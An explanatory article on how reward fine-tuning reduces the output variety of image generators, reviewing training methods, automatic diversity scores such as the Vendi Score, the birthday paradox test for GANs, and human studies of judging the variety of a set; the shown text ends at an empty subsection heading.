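# Human judgments of whole image sets as a test for diversity loss in reward-tuned image generators

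## Reward fine-tuning, mode collapse and the limits of rating single images

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. It starts each picture from random noise, so someone who enters "a portrait of a fisherman" four times should get four different fishermen. Developers often train a generator further to make its pictures more attractive or truer to the prompt, and one common method is reward fine-tuning. A reward model, a network usually trained on people's choices between images, takes one image with its prompt and returns a score. The training pushes the generator towards images that score higher. PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward are widely used reward models.

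Reward fine-tuning tends to improve the pictures, but it can also make them more alike. Four pictures of a fisherman, for example, may end up with the same face, pose and golden light. Diversity loss means that a generator's outputs differ less from one another than those of the base model (the same generator before reward fine-tuning). Mode collapse is the severe case, in which nearly all outputs belong to one or a few visual types.

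Someone who looks at a single fisherman cannot notice any of this. A per-sample rating is a human score for one image or a preference between two, and it gives no information about what the generator would have made from a different starting point. A set-level judgment is a human judgment about several images seen together, such as which of two grids is more varied.

### From a seed and a prompt to an image

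Most of the generators at issue are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to real images in graded amounts, and the network learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise. The network estimates the noise in the picture given the prompt, the program removes some of it, and the cycle repeats, typically 40 or 50 times, until a clean picture remains. *ImageReFL* (Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues, 2025) describes each step as a weighted sum of the current noisy picture, the network's noise estimate and a little fresh noise. The sampling procedure sets the weights for each step.

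The seed is the number that fixes the random starting noise. If the sampler adds fresh noise along the way, the same random number generator can supply that too. Flow matching models, a newer family, normally follow a fixed path from noise to image without adding fresh noise, so the prompt and seed determine the image.

For a given prompt, the generator maps each seed to an image, and the variety a user sees is the variety of those images across all seeds. A collapsed model still produces an image for every seed, but nearly all of the images look alike.

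Sorokin and colleagues note from earlier research that composition, background and pose mostly settle in the early steps of generation, and later steps fill in detail. A change to the network that affects the early steps can therefore make layouts converge across images, while a change confined to the last few steps would mostly affect texture and finish.

### How reward fine-tuning changes the generator

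The goal of the training fits in one line. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, state it as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\,x_T}\left[\,r(\mathrm{sample}(\theta, c, x_T),\, c)\,\right]$$

Fine-tuning maximizes the average reward $r$ over images that the network, with its current weights $\theta$, generates from sampled prompts $c$ and sampled starting noise $x_T$. The formula does not compare outputs with one another.

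Developers have two main ways of raising $J$. One is to backpropagate through the reward, which means computing how a small change in each of the generator's weights would affect the score, then adjusting the weights to raise it. This needs a reward with a gradient. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), a survey, points out that human preference has no gradient, but a network standing in for it does. DRaFT, by Clark and colleagues, carries the gradient from the finished image back through the sampling steps. Because backpropagating through all 50 steps takes a lot of memory and can make the gradients explode, they also backpropagated through fewer steps, and found that using only the last step was the most compute-efficient. An earlier method, ReFL, stops the denoising at a random step near the end, uses the network to predict the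 finished image in one jump, and scores the prediction.

Training only the last denoising steps can still change an image's composition, because the network uses the same weights at every step. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that a ReFL-tuned network may start making changes that raise the reward early in denoising, even though no gradient passed through those steps. They also report that its outputs lose variety as training goes on.

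The other way is reinforcement learning, which needs only the score itself, so it also works for rewards that have no gradient, such as the size of an image file after compression. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced DDPO, which treats denoising as a chain of decisions. Each decision turns the current noisy picture into a slightly cleaner one, and only the final image is scored. The cleaner picture is drawn from a normal distribution, whose probabilities are easy to compute, so the algorithm can raise the probability of the decisions that led to high-scoring images. DDPO is slower than methods that use the reward's gradient. Clark and colleagues found that DRaFT reached a given level on one aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO.

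Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, brought a related algorithm to flow matching models. Because those models normally sample without fresh noise, the method first adds randomness to the sampling path so that there is something to explore. It then generates a group of $G$ images for one prompt and gives each an advantage:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

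Training makes images that score above the group average more likely and the rest less likely, and it limits how far one update can go. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this loop as the generic recipe for such training. The algorithm compares only the scores in the group, not the images themselves, so if two near-duplicates both score well, both become more likely.

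Many versions of this training add a KL penalty, which grows as the tuned model's behaviour drifts from the base model's. A model that stays close to a varied base model has to stay fairly varied itself, so the penalty helps preserve variety even though it does not measure it directly.

### What an average rating leaves out

Suppose a generator can produce four types of image for some prompt, and raters give them 3.8, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.2 on a five-point scale. The base model makes all four equally often, so its mean rating is 4.0. After fine-tuning, the model makes only the highest-rated type, so its mean rating rises to 4.2. The ratings correctly show that quality improved, but they don't show that the model has stopped making the other three types.

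The same holds for any number of types. If the model makes type $k$ with probability $p_k$ and raters give that type $r_k$, the mean rating is

$$\bar r = \sum_k p_k r_k \;\le\; \max_k r_k$$

The mean rating is a weighted average across image types, so it reaches its maximum only when the model puts all its probability on the best-rated type (or on several types tied for best). The mean rating therefore not only fails to detect collapse but is highest when the model collapses onto the favourite type.

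Showing raters one image from each model side by side does not reveal the collapse. If raters always prefer the better-rated type and split ties evenly, the collapsed model wins whenever the base model draws one of its three weaker types, which happens three times in four. The remaining quarter of comparisons are ties, and the collapsed model wins half of them. Its win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters choose its image, is therefore 7/8, or 87.5%.

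The spread of the ratings can sometimes reveal a loss of diversity. The collapsed model's images would all be rated about 4.2, while the base model's ranged from 3.8 to 4.2. But a model that makes only one of the two types rated 4.0 would get the same ratings as a model that alternates between them, with the same mean and spread, even though the second model makes twice as many types. Collecting more single-image ratings would not reveal this difference.

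A grid of images can reveal the collapse. If the base model makes four types of image equally often, four images from different seeds are all the same type with probability $(1/4)^3 = 1/64$, because each of the other three must match the first. For the collapsed model, the probability is 1. Grid size matters, since two images from the base model would match one time in four. Partial collapse is harder to identify. A model that makes one type 90% of the time fills a grid of four with that type about 66% of the time, so one uniform grid cannot distinguish it from a fully collapsed model, and a study needs many grids per model.

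This argument takes for granted that a rating depends only on the image and its prompt. It also shows only what the average favours, and training may stop well short of that point. (The researchers behind Annealed Importance Guidance prove that maximising reward with no penalty does end in a single output, and those behind DiverseGRPO give an equation for how visual types compete during training.)

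In practice, models do get close to it. Clark and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 towards an aesthetic score, using 45 prompts that each named a common animal. The images improved at first, but the model "eventually collapsed to producing very similar high-reward images". They read this as a fault in the reward, which had failed to capture what people wanted from the generator. That seems right, but on the argument above, even a reward that perfectly matched human ratings of single images would have the same fault.

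The clearest case comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore twice, once with a KL penalty and once without. Without it, the outputs converged on a single style and different seeds gave nearly identical pictures. They then scored each model with five automatic measures of single images, on a general set of test prompts:

| Score for single images (higher is better) | Base model | Tuned, no KL penalty (collapsed) | Tuned, with KL penalty |
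|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 5.39 | 6.15 | 5.92 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 4.07 | 4.16 | 4.22 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| PickScore | 22.34 | 23.56 | 23.53 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.33 | 3.57 | 3.66 |

The collapsed model beats the base model on all five scores. Compared with the version that kept its variety, it is ahead on two and slightly behind on three, and no one could guess from those small gaps that one of the two models had nearly stopped responding to its seed. This evidence is limited because the scores come from networks rather than people, Liu and colleagues themselves suspect that PickScore overlaps with the measures they used to check it, and they show the collapse through sample images but don't quantify it.

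The case is also relevant to a disagreement about whether to use the KL penalty. Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) omit it in *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*, partly because earlier work found that it made no difference to final performance. The Flow-GRPO results are consistent with that finding if performance means reward. On the prompts for the PickScore task, the model trained without the penalty scored 23.41 and the model trained with it scored 23.31. The two models differed in how much their images varied, which the reward does not measure.

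### Variety for one prompt and sameness across prompts

A model's images can all look the same in two ways. The model may produce the same picture for a given prompt whatever the seed, so that "a portrait of a fisherman" always gives the same man facing left on the same pier. Or it may give images for different prompts the same look, so that a fisherman, a nurse and a medieval queen share a jawline and a soft light from behind. The collapse in Flow-GRPO showed both faults. Sorokin and colleagues show the second in a model they trained by ReFL on a version of HPSv2. As training went on, the model produced similar faces for different prompts and put the same spots of light in the backgrounds.

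Either fault can occur without the other. A model could draw every fisherman in a new pose and setting but always in the same glossy style. Another could give each prompt its own style but produce the same picture for every seed.

The layout of an image grid determines which kind of diversity loss a rater can see. A grid of images made from one prompt with different seeds shows how much the outputs for that prompt vary. A grid with one image for each of many prompts shows whether the images share a style, though the rater has to ignore differences in subject matter that come from the prompts. A larger grid can show both, with a row for each prompt and several seeds along the row. The rater can then look along a row to see how much the seed changes, and down the columns to see whether one style runs through all the images.

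The tuned model's grid needs to be compared with one from the base model for the same prompts, because some prompts leave little room for variation. Four pictures of "a red circle on a white background" should look alike, so their similarity is evidence of diversity loss only if the base model's pictures were more varied.

### Automatic scores for variety

Human judgments cost money and time, so researchers usually measure variety by computer, and four scores come up again and again.

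Mean pairwise distance is the average dissimilarity over all pairs of images in a set. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and the distance between two images is the distance between their features; LPIPS, DreamSim, DINO and CLIP are common choices of network or measure. Computed over images from one prompt, it tracks variety across seeds. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, used the LPIPS and DreamSim versions to follow Stable Diffusion 1.5 through training on an aesthetic score, and found that variety fell under ReFL, DRaFT and DDPO alike. In a further experiment, where training had only a limited number of reward queries, two methods finished with almost the same mean aesthetic score, 7.80 and 7.87, while their DreamSim distances were 0.24 and 0.53. (ImageReward, a per-image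 score, also separated those two methods sharply, so this was not a case that only a diversity measure could catch.)

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) fits one bell-shaped distribution to the features of the generated images and another to those of a reference set, then reports the distance between the two. Lower is better. Recall is the share of the reference distribution that the generated images cover. Both metrics need a reference set and usually pool images from many prompts, so they are poor measures of variety across seeds. Sorokin and colleagues note that FID is not sensitive to variation within a prompt. A model that gave the same image every time for a given prompt could still cover a good part of the reference set across 10,000 varied prompts.

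The Vendi Score needs no reference set. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, took the idea from ecology, where the effective number of species in a population depends on how evenly its members are spread among species. For $n$ images, fill an $n \times n$ table $K$ with the similarity of every pair, from 0 for wholly dissimilar to 1 for identical. Divide the table by $n$ and find its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$, which are never negative and always add up to 1. The score is

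$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

where $0 \log 0$ counts as 0. Eigenvalues may be unfamiliar, but in simple cases they are just the shares of the set that belong to each type. Four images give:

| Set of four images | Eigenvalues | Vendi Score | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Three identical, one different | 3/4, 1/4, 0, 0 | 1.75 | 0.50 |
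| Two identical pairs | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| All dissimilar | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 4 | 1 |

For the two pairs, the sum in the exponent is $\log 2$, so the score is 2. The score always lies between 1 and $n$, as the more recent taxonomy *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) also states. It can therefore be read as the effective number of distinct images in the set.

Mean pairwise distance cannot be read this way, and it becomes less sensitive as the number of types grows. In a very large set of equally common, wholly dissimilar types, going from 50 types to 100 raises the mean distance only from 0.98 to 0.99, while the Vendi Score doubles. Among models that generate molecules, Friedman and Dieng found one that ranked near the top for average dissimilarity but last on the Vendi Score, because it had produced widely separated clusters of exact or near duplicates.

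Real images seldom have a similarity of 0, so Vendi Scores are lower than a person's count would be. If four images all have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, the score is about 1.8, though a viewer might well call them four different pictures. The scale depends on the choice of features, so scores from different features are not comparable, and neither are scores from sets of different sizes. The score also does not measure quality. Random noise scores high, so Friedman and Dieng advise using a quality measure alongside it.

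Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024), in *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, used DDPO to tune a diffusion model of faces towards an aesthetic score and computed the Vendi Score on 2,142 images before and after. The mean aesthetic score rose from 5.11 to 5.55, but the Vendi Score with CLIP features fell from 10.34 to 4.55, so the effective number of distinct faces dropped by more than half. With raw pixels instead of CLIP features, the Vendi Score fell from 2.80 to 1.53.

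Barceló and colleagues then swapped the reward for one that favoured small image files, and the Vendi Score rose to 13.04 with CLIP features and 6.51 with raw pixels. So reward fine-tuning does not always lower measured variety, and the effect depends heavily on the reward. They do not count the rise as a success, because a higher score does not guarantee that the images stay within the range of what the base model produced, and many of the new images had turned dark. They had no raters look at the sets, so it is unknown whether people would have found the darker faces more varied than the originals.

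## The birthday paradox test: looking for duplicates in a batch from a GAN

Mode collapse was a familiar problem before developers began fine-tuning image generators on rewards. In 2017 the leading image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains two networks at once, a generator that turns random noise into images and a discriminator that learns to tell those images from real ones. The generator is trained to fool the discriminator, and it can sometimes do so by producing only a limited range of convincing images. In their survey *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, Padala and Gujar (2018) describe the result as sharp images that lack variation.

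Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, wanted to know how many different images a trained GAN could make. Earlier theory had shown that a GAN's training could look successful even if its generator made fairly few, but nobody knew whether this happened in practice. The usual checks looked for a different fault, namely copying from the training images. Counting directly was hopeless, because no one can look through hundreds of thousands of pictures, and a small change in lighting or pose can throw off software that compares them. So they split the work between software and a person:

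1. Generate a batch of images.
2. Have software pick out the most similar pairs, say 20 of them.
3. Have a person look at those pairs and decide whether any are duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches.

The aim is to find the batch size at which about half of all batches contain a duplicate. The person judges the batch as a set, but only on whether any two pictures in it match, not on how varied it is.

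### From a batch size to a number of images

The test is named after a well-known puzzle. In a room of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is slightly better than even, although there are 365 possible birthdays. Twenty-three seems too few because people think of matches with their own birthday, but any two people can match, and 23 people make 253 pairs.

Now suppose a generator can make $N$ different images, all equally likely. In a batch of $m$, the second image differs from the first with probability $1 - 1/N$, the third differs from both with probability $1 - 2/N$, and so on. The chance of no repeat at all is

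$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\left(1-\frac{2}{N}\right)\cdots\left(1-\frac{m-1}{N}\right) \approx e^{-m^2/2N}$$

when $m$ is much smaller than $N$. Setting this to one half gives $m \approx 1.18\sqrt{N}$, or, turned round, $N \approx 0.72\,m^2$. Arora and Zhang drop the constant and simply square the batch size, which is close enough for a test this rough. If half of all batches of 400 contain a duplicate, their rule gives 160,000 images and the fuller formula about 115,000.

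A GAN's output varies continuously, so two images will almost never match pixel for pixel. The person therefore looks for near-duplicates, and $N$ becomes the number of images that a person would call different.

### What Arora and Zhang found

They used two main datasets. CelebA has more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. CIFAR-10 has pictures 32 pixels square, in ten classes of 6,000 each. The model they tested on CIFAR-10, a Stacked GAN, takes a class label as input, so they ran the test separately for each class. A text-to-image model could be tested prompt by prompt in much the same way.

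| Model and images | Batch size at which about half of batches have a duplicate | Estimated number of images (batch size squared) |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN and MIX+DCGAN, faces | about 400 | 160,000 |
| ALI, faces | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Stacked GAN: aeroplane, bird, deer, ship | 500 | 250,000 |
| Stacked GAN: dog | 300 | 90,000 |
| Stacked GAN: horse | 200 | 40,000 |
| Stacked GAN: cat, truck | 100 | 10,000 |
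| Stacked GAN: automobile, frog | 50 | 2,500 |

DCGAN was a standard design, MIX+DCGAN combined three DCGANs, and ALI also trained a network to work backwards from an image to its noise. The two DCGAN models seemed to make fewer distinct faces than there were photographs in the training set. They weren't copying those photographs, though, since the closest ones looked quite different from the duplicated faces. ALI did better, but Arora and Zhang still thought a million distinct faces was low.

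They also report that 90% of batches of 640 from the two DCGAN models contained duplicates. With 115,000 equally likely faces, the formula gives about 83%, which is reasonably close.

In what they call a crude first test, they then trained DCGANs with discriminators of eight different sizes. The estimated number of faces rose roughly in line with the discriminator's size before levelling off, as the earlier theory suggested it might.

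Two other attempts failed. Variational autoencoders, an older kind of generator, produced faces whose eyes, hair and mouths were too blurry for a person to tell whether two faces matched. When the researchers tried a DCGAN trained on photographs of bedrooms, the software kept picking out corrupted images with the same noise pattern, and the closest remaining pairs didn't look alike. A person can only judge whether two pictures match if they are sharp, which most pictures from current generators are.

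### The same arithmetic in a grid of four

The studies of reward-tuned models show raters far fewer images than 400. With a grid of four the calculation is short enough to do exactly. If a model makes ten types of image for a prompt, all equally often, the chance that four images are all of different types is $1 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.504$. A repeat therefore appears in 49.6% of grids, or about half. For other numbers of types:

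| Equally likely types | Grids of four with at least one repeat |
|---|---|
| 4 | 91% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 27% |
| 50 | 12% |
| 100 | 6% |

(Squaring the batch size would give 16 types instead of ten. The shortcut is poor for batches this small.)

So a repeat in one grid is weak evidence of collapse, because a model with ten types produces a repeat in about half of its grids. Over 20 grids, a model with ten types would show a repeat in about ten and a model with 20 types in five or six, a difference that chance could easily hide. Over 100 grids, the expected counts are 50 and 27, which are hard to confuse. A small grid does little to distinguish a model with 100 types from one with 1,000, since repeats are rare in both.

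### When one image is very common

All of this assumes that the images are equally likely. Arora and Zhang give the counterexample of a model that produces one image 10% of the time and otherwise draws from an enormous number of others. About half of all batches of 17 would contain that image at least twice, and squaring the batch size would give an estimate of about 290 images, even if the model could make a million. The Vendi Score for that million-image model's whole output would be about 350,000 if the images were all completely dissimilar.

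In the bedroom experiment, 43 of 900 generated images (about 5%) had the same noise pattern. The Stacked GAN returned one fixed picture of a car very often, so its estimate of 2,500 for automobiles probably reflects that picture more than how many different cars the model could generate.

The same ambiguity affects small grids. A model that produces one type of image 39% of the time and otherwise never repeats itself will show a repeat in about half of its four-image grids, as will a model with ten equally likely types.

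Arora and Zhang reply that such unevenness is itself a failure of training. That seems a good answer if the goal is to detect mode collapse, since someone who gets the same picture one time in ten has reason to complain. But it means the test is better at detecting a lack of diversity than at estimating how many distinct images a model can produce. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018), a review, also notes that the birthday theorem assumes uniform sampling. Distinguishing a model that can produce few images from one that produces some images too often takes another measurement. For example, *Black-Box Diagnosis and Calibration on GAN Intra-Mode Collapse* (2021) takes one image and estimates how similar the model's other outputs are to it on average.

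### What the software leaves out

A batch of 400 contains 79,800 pairs, and the person sees only the 20 that the software ranks as most similar. If a true duplicate is ranked 21st, the person never sees it. For faces, Arora and Zhang ranked pairs by pixel differences, which worked because the faces were centred and aligned. Pixel differences were not useful on CIFAR-10, so they instead compared features from a network trained to classify the images.

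The visual check ensures "no false positives" (*Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures*, 2017), but the person cannot recover duplicates that the software missed. Better software could only find more duplicates and so lower the estimate, which is why Arora and Zhang treat their figures as upper bounds. A finding of low variety is therefore more reliable than a finding of high variety. The estimate of a million for ALI might be high because ALI made more distinct faces, or partly because its duplicates were harder for the software to find.

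A grid of four doesn't have this problem. It has six pairs, and a rater can check them all.

*A Classification-Based Study of Covariate Shift in GAN Distributions* (2017) objects that the test relies too heavily on manual annotation. Each batch has only twenty pairs to check, but finding the batch size at which half the batches contain a duplicate takes many batches. Estimating the share of batches with a duplicate to within about ten percentage points takes around 100 batches, or 2,000 pairs, for each model and batch size. Arora and Zhang don't report how many batches they used.

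### What counts as a duplicate

The third and most serious objection is that Arora and Zhang ask whether people would consider two images duplicates but give no written rule for deciding and no figures on whether different judges agreed.

The choice of rule matters a lot even for real photographs. CelebA's pictures show about 11,000 people. If "duplicate" meant "the same person", half of all batches of about 125 real photographs would contain one, even if every celebrity appeared equally often. The rule must therefore have been stricter, something like "nearly the same picture". Yet when Arora and Zhang argue that a million faces is low, they point out that most people know several thousand others and the only doppelgängers among them are twins. That argument is about how many different people there are, so it doesn't fit a count of different pictures well.

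In *Estimating the Support Size of GANs for High Energy Physics Detector Simulation* (2020), Jaruskova and Vallecorsa got very different estimates for the same GAN depending on how they defined a duplicate. The GAN imitated the three-dimensional pattern of energy that a particle leaves in a detector. They drew 1,000 random batches of each size and identified duplicates using numerical thresholds rather than human judgment. When two outputs counted as duplicates if their energy had a similar shape along each of three axes, a batch of 20 images had a 50% chance of containing a duplicate, for an estimate of 400 distinct images. When the total energy also had to match, the batch size rose to 80 and the estimate to 6,400. Jaruskova and Vallecorsa call the choice of definition the strongest limitation of the approach, and they add that a person would probably not have called even the closest pair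 duplicates.

They did add a comparison that the original study lacked, running the same test on data from the conventional simulator that the GAN was imitating. Under the looser rule, it took more than 200 of the simulator's images to reach the halfway point, compared with 20 of the GAN's. Neither estimate means much as a count, but the gap between them is good evidence that the GAN's outputs were less varied. A study of reward fine-tuning can make the same kind of comparison by applying one rule to both the tuned model and its base model.

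Boddeti, Sreekumar and Ross (2023), in *On the Biometric Capacity of Generative Face Models*, used a different method and also found that the result depends on the rule for a match. They estimated how many distinct identities a model could make by comparing how much of a face-recognition network's feature space is covered by all the model's faces with how much is covered by one identity. For StyleGAN3, a later GAN, their upper bound was 1.43 million identities with a strict rule, 17,960 with a looser one and 562 with one looser still.

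Images from a reward-tuned model can share a style, a face and a light source and still differ in pose and background, so a person looking for near-identical pictures might find no duplicates in a batch that looks monotonous. A looser definition of a duplicate would catch this similarity, but the rater would then have to decide which resemblances count. A later test from Google DeepMind specifies the attribute and counts its distinct values.

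### Later versions, with and without diffusion models

Most later versions replaced the person with software. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) used FaceNet, a face-recognition network, to decide whether two faces were the same. More than half of batches of 250 contained duplicates, which gave an estimate of about 60,000 distinct faces, three times the size of the training set. *GAIT* (2019) counted two images as a match if the distance between them was below a threshold. It set the threshold by looking for a value that gave an estimate of about ten for real handwritten digits. This is a sensible way to calibrate the test when the right number is known, but it isn't known for a subject like fishermen.

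*Spatial Functa* (2023) applied similar arithmetic to diffusion models. It generated 5,000 images for each CIFAR-10 class and matched each to its nearest training image. If a model had memorised all 5,000 training images in a class and drew them equally often, its images should match about 3,161 different ones. The overfitted models matched significantly fewer, so they had either dropped some of the training images or drawn them very unevenly.

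Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them*, turned this kind of count into a score. They match each generated image to its closest real one, count how many different real images are matched, and estimate the total that would best explain that count. They divide this by the result for real data, because the feature networks they tried underestimated the variety of even real photographs. No model they tested exceeded 77% of the diversity of its training data. They also argue that a lack of diversity, unlike poor quality, is hard to detect by eye. This is plausible for a model's whole range of output, which they measured, but less so for a few images from one prompt.

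Boddeti and colleagues came closer to the original test, though they weren't counting repeats. They used software to find similar pairs among 50,000 faces from a diffusion model and 50,000 from a newer GAN. The researchers judged that even the most similar pairs didn't show the same person. If either model had been limited to 160,000 equally likely faces, a sample of 50,000 would have contained about 7,800 repeated pairs. Neither model was reward-tuned or took a text prompt.

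*Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) holds the prompt fixed and changes the seed. For some prompts, diffusion models return nearly the same image whatever the seed, and this collapse is distinctive enough for a model's owner to recognise a copy of the model. A network trained to detect copied images scored the similarity, and no person confirmed the matches.

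## Whether people can judge the variety of a set: experiments with text and with crowds of faces

In the birthday paradox test, a person only has to decide whether two pictures match. Raters in the studies of reward-tuned generators have the harder task of judging how varied a whole set is, or which of two sets is more varied, and it isn't obvious that people can do this reliably. Researchers treat human judgment as the standard for quality and measure software against it, but almost nobody had checked whether it could also serve as the standard for variety until a 2020 study, which used sentences rather than images.

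### Sets whose variety is known in advance

To check raters, researchers need sets whose variety they already know. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, had crowdworkers write them. Each worker read a short text and wrote five responses, as different as possible in content and structure. The same worker then picked one of the five and rephrased it five times, keeping the meaning. One varied set of responses to a question about what someone had missed in the first 20 minutes included "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?", while a uniform one included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull".

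The experiment used 200 sets for each of three tasks: ending a four-sentence story, replying to a comment from Reddit, and completing a sentence from its first three words. Other workers then rated the variety of each set from 1 to 5, with ten ratings per set. If people can judge variety, a single cut-off on these ratings should separate the varied sets from the uniform ones. The table gives the share of sets that fall on the correct side of the best cut-off. Guessing would get about half right.

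| Task | Human ratings | Best automatic score | Share of distinct word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story endings | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| Replies | 81% | 79% | 67% |
| Sentence completions | 89% | 82% | 68% |

The ratings beat every automatic score, though only narrowly for replies. Tevet and Berant also report rank correlations of 0.85, 0.63 and 0.78 between the ratings and the type of set. These are stronger than they look, because with two equally large groups and no tied ratings, even perfect separation gives only $\sqrt{3}/2$, or about 0.87. The 0.85 for story endings is close to that maximum.

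The varied sets had somewhat more varied wording, so raters might have been responding to vocabulary. To rule this out, the researchers selected sets for which counting distinct word sequences did not help identify the varied ones. People still classified 90%, 85% and 94% of these sets correctly, compared with 85%, 79% and 90% for the best automatic scores. This is good evidence that raters were judging meaning.

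However, this evidence is about extreme cases. The workers had tried to make one set as varied as they could and the other not varied at all, which resembles comparing a healthy generator with a fully collapsed one. People would have to make finer judgments to detect a partial loss of diversity.

### Rating one set, rating pairs, or comparing two sets

Tevet and Berant used language models to generate sets of text at 100 temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words, so higher temperatures should give more varied text. They then checked how closely people's ratings of variety followed the temperature.

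For the Reddit replies, some workers rated the variety of a set of five as a whole. Others rated the similarity of two replies at a time, and the researchers averaged these ratings over all ten pairs in a set, which is a human version of mean pairwise distance. Whole-set ratings had a rank correlation of 0.81 with temperature, and pair ratings had one of 0.74. The pair ratings also cost about three times as much, $1,120 against $360 for an experiment with 200 sets. This is a single task and the gap in correlation isn't huge, but there is no sign that the more expensive method measures variety better.

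They also compared absolute ratings of single sets with rankings, in which workers saw two sets for the same text and said which was more varied. The correlations below relate ratings to the set's temperature, and rankings to the difference in temperature between the two sets.

| Task | People rating one set | People comparing two | Word-sequence score, one set | Word-sequence score, two sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
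| Story endings | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Replies | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Sentence completions | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

People did clearly better when comparing sets, picking the one with the higher temperature 88% to 90% of the time. But most of the automatic scores improved too, so part of the gain probably comes from the task rather than from the raters. Some texts leave less room for variety than others, and comparing sets for the same text removes that source of noise for both people and software. Tevet and Berant call the result inconclusive. A study of reward fine-tuning can use comparisons regardless of why they work better, since it always has a base model to compare with. But a ranking doesn't show how large the difference is. A tuned model could lose every comparison because it had collapsed or because it was slightly but consistently less varied.

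In *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used much the same approach with newer language models. Three people compared sets generated at different temperatures, and the resulting rankings correlated with temperature at 0.92 to 0.98. These figures are higher partly because each comes from a ranking built from many comparisons, which averages out individual mistakes.

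Single-set ratings tracked temperature less closely than a simple word count did. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature changes wording more than meaning. Another possible reason is that high temperatures also produce nonsense. In a story about a fire next door, one ending generated at temperature 1.1 was "It turned out to be a mechanic." Raters may have been reluctant to rate such a set as varied.

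### Quality, context and the number of items

Tevet and Berant had seen that reluctance in pilot experiments with graduate students in language processing. When a set was varied but poorly written, people rated its variety low. In the main experiments, the researchers therefore had workers rate the quality of one response first, then told them to ignore quality when judging variety. The idea seems to be that people who have already had a chance to mark a response down for quality won't do it again when judging variety. That is plausible, but the researchers don't report the size of the bias or compare ratings with and without the quality question, so it is unknown how much of the bias this method removes.

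The pilots led to two more changes in the design. To make sure that workers read the text that the responses were answering, the researchers had them write a response of their own before rating anyone else's. And because the students found sets of more than ten responses difficult to judge, the main experiments stayed at or below that number. (The researchers give no figures for either of these problems.)

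They measured how many ratings a study needs. As they added sets and raters, the results became stable at about 200 sets with ten ratings per set.

Workers were about as accurate when rating variety of content specifically as when rating variety in general. Ratings of form should have correlated only weakly with the type of set, because both types were supposed to be varied in wording, but the correlations were 0.35, 0.56 and 0.40. The 0.56, for replies, is well above the 0.34 for the count of distinct word sequences, which suggests that some workers let differences in meaning influence their ratings of form.

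### Sets of captions for one image

*Describing like Humans* (Wang and Chan, 2019), an earlier study of software that writes captions for photographs, had no known answers to check people's judgments against. For each of 100 images, three workers saw nine sets of captions, one by people and eight by different models or methods, and scored the diversity of each set from 0 to 1. The instructions defined diversity as differences in words, phrases, sentence structure, meaning "or other factors that impact diversity", so workers could weigh these as they liked.

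The researchers compared the scores with their own measure, Self-CIDEr. Like the Vendi Score, it starts from a table of similarities between every pair in the set. For $m$ captions with eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_m$, it is

$$\mathrm{div} = -\log_m \frac{\sqrt{\lambda_1}}{\sum_{i=1}^m \sqrt{\lambda_i}}$$

which is 0 if all the captions are the same and 1 if they have nothing in common. Its rank correlation with the human scores was 0.62 over all sets, against 0.58 for an older measure based on overlapping words. When the researchers ranked the nine sets separately for each image and averaged the correlations, the figures were 0.67 and 0.64.

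A correlation of about 0.6 is hard to interpret. The measure may miss things that people notice, or an average over three people may be noisy. The workers also had a lot to read. Each model wrote ten captions per image and people had written five, so anyone who saw the complete sets had to read 85 captions per photograph. Because Wang and Chan didn't control how varied the sets were, their experiment can show that people and software partly agree, but not which judgments are right.

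Their captioning models do show that rewards can reduce diversity in text as well as in images. CIDEr, from which Self-CIDEr takes its name, scores a caption by its overlap with captions that people wrote for the same photograph. The models trained by reinforcement learning to raise that score used a much smaller vocabulary, and one of them wrote almost the same caption every time, even with random sampling. Mixing the original training objective back in restored some of the variety, much as a KL penalty can in an image generator.

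### Variance in a crowd of faces

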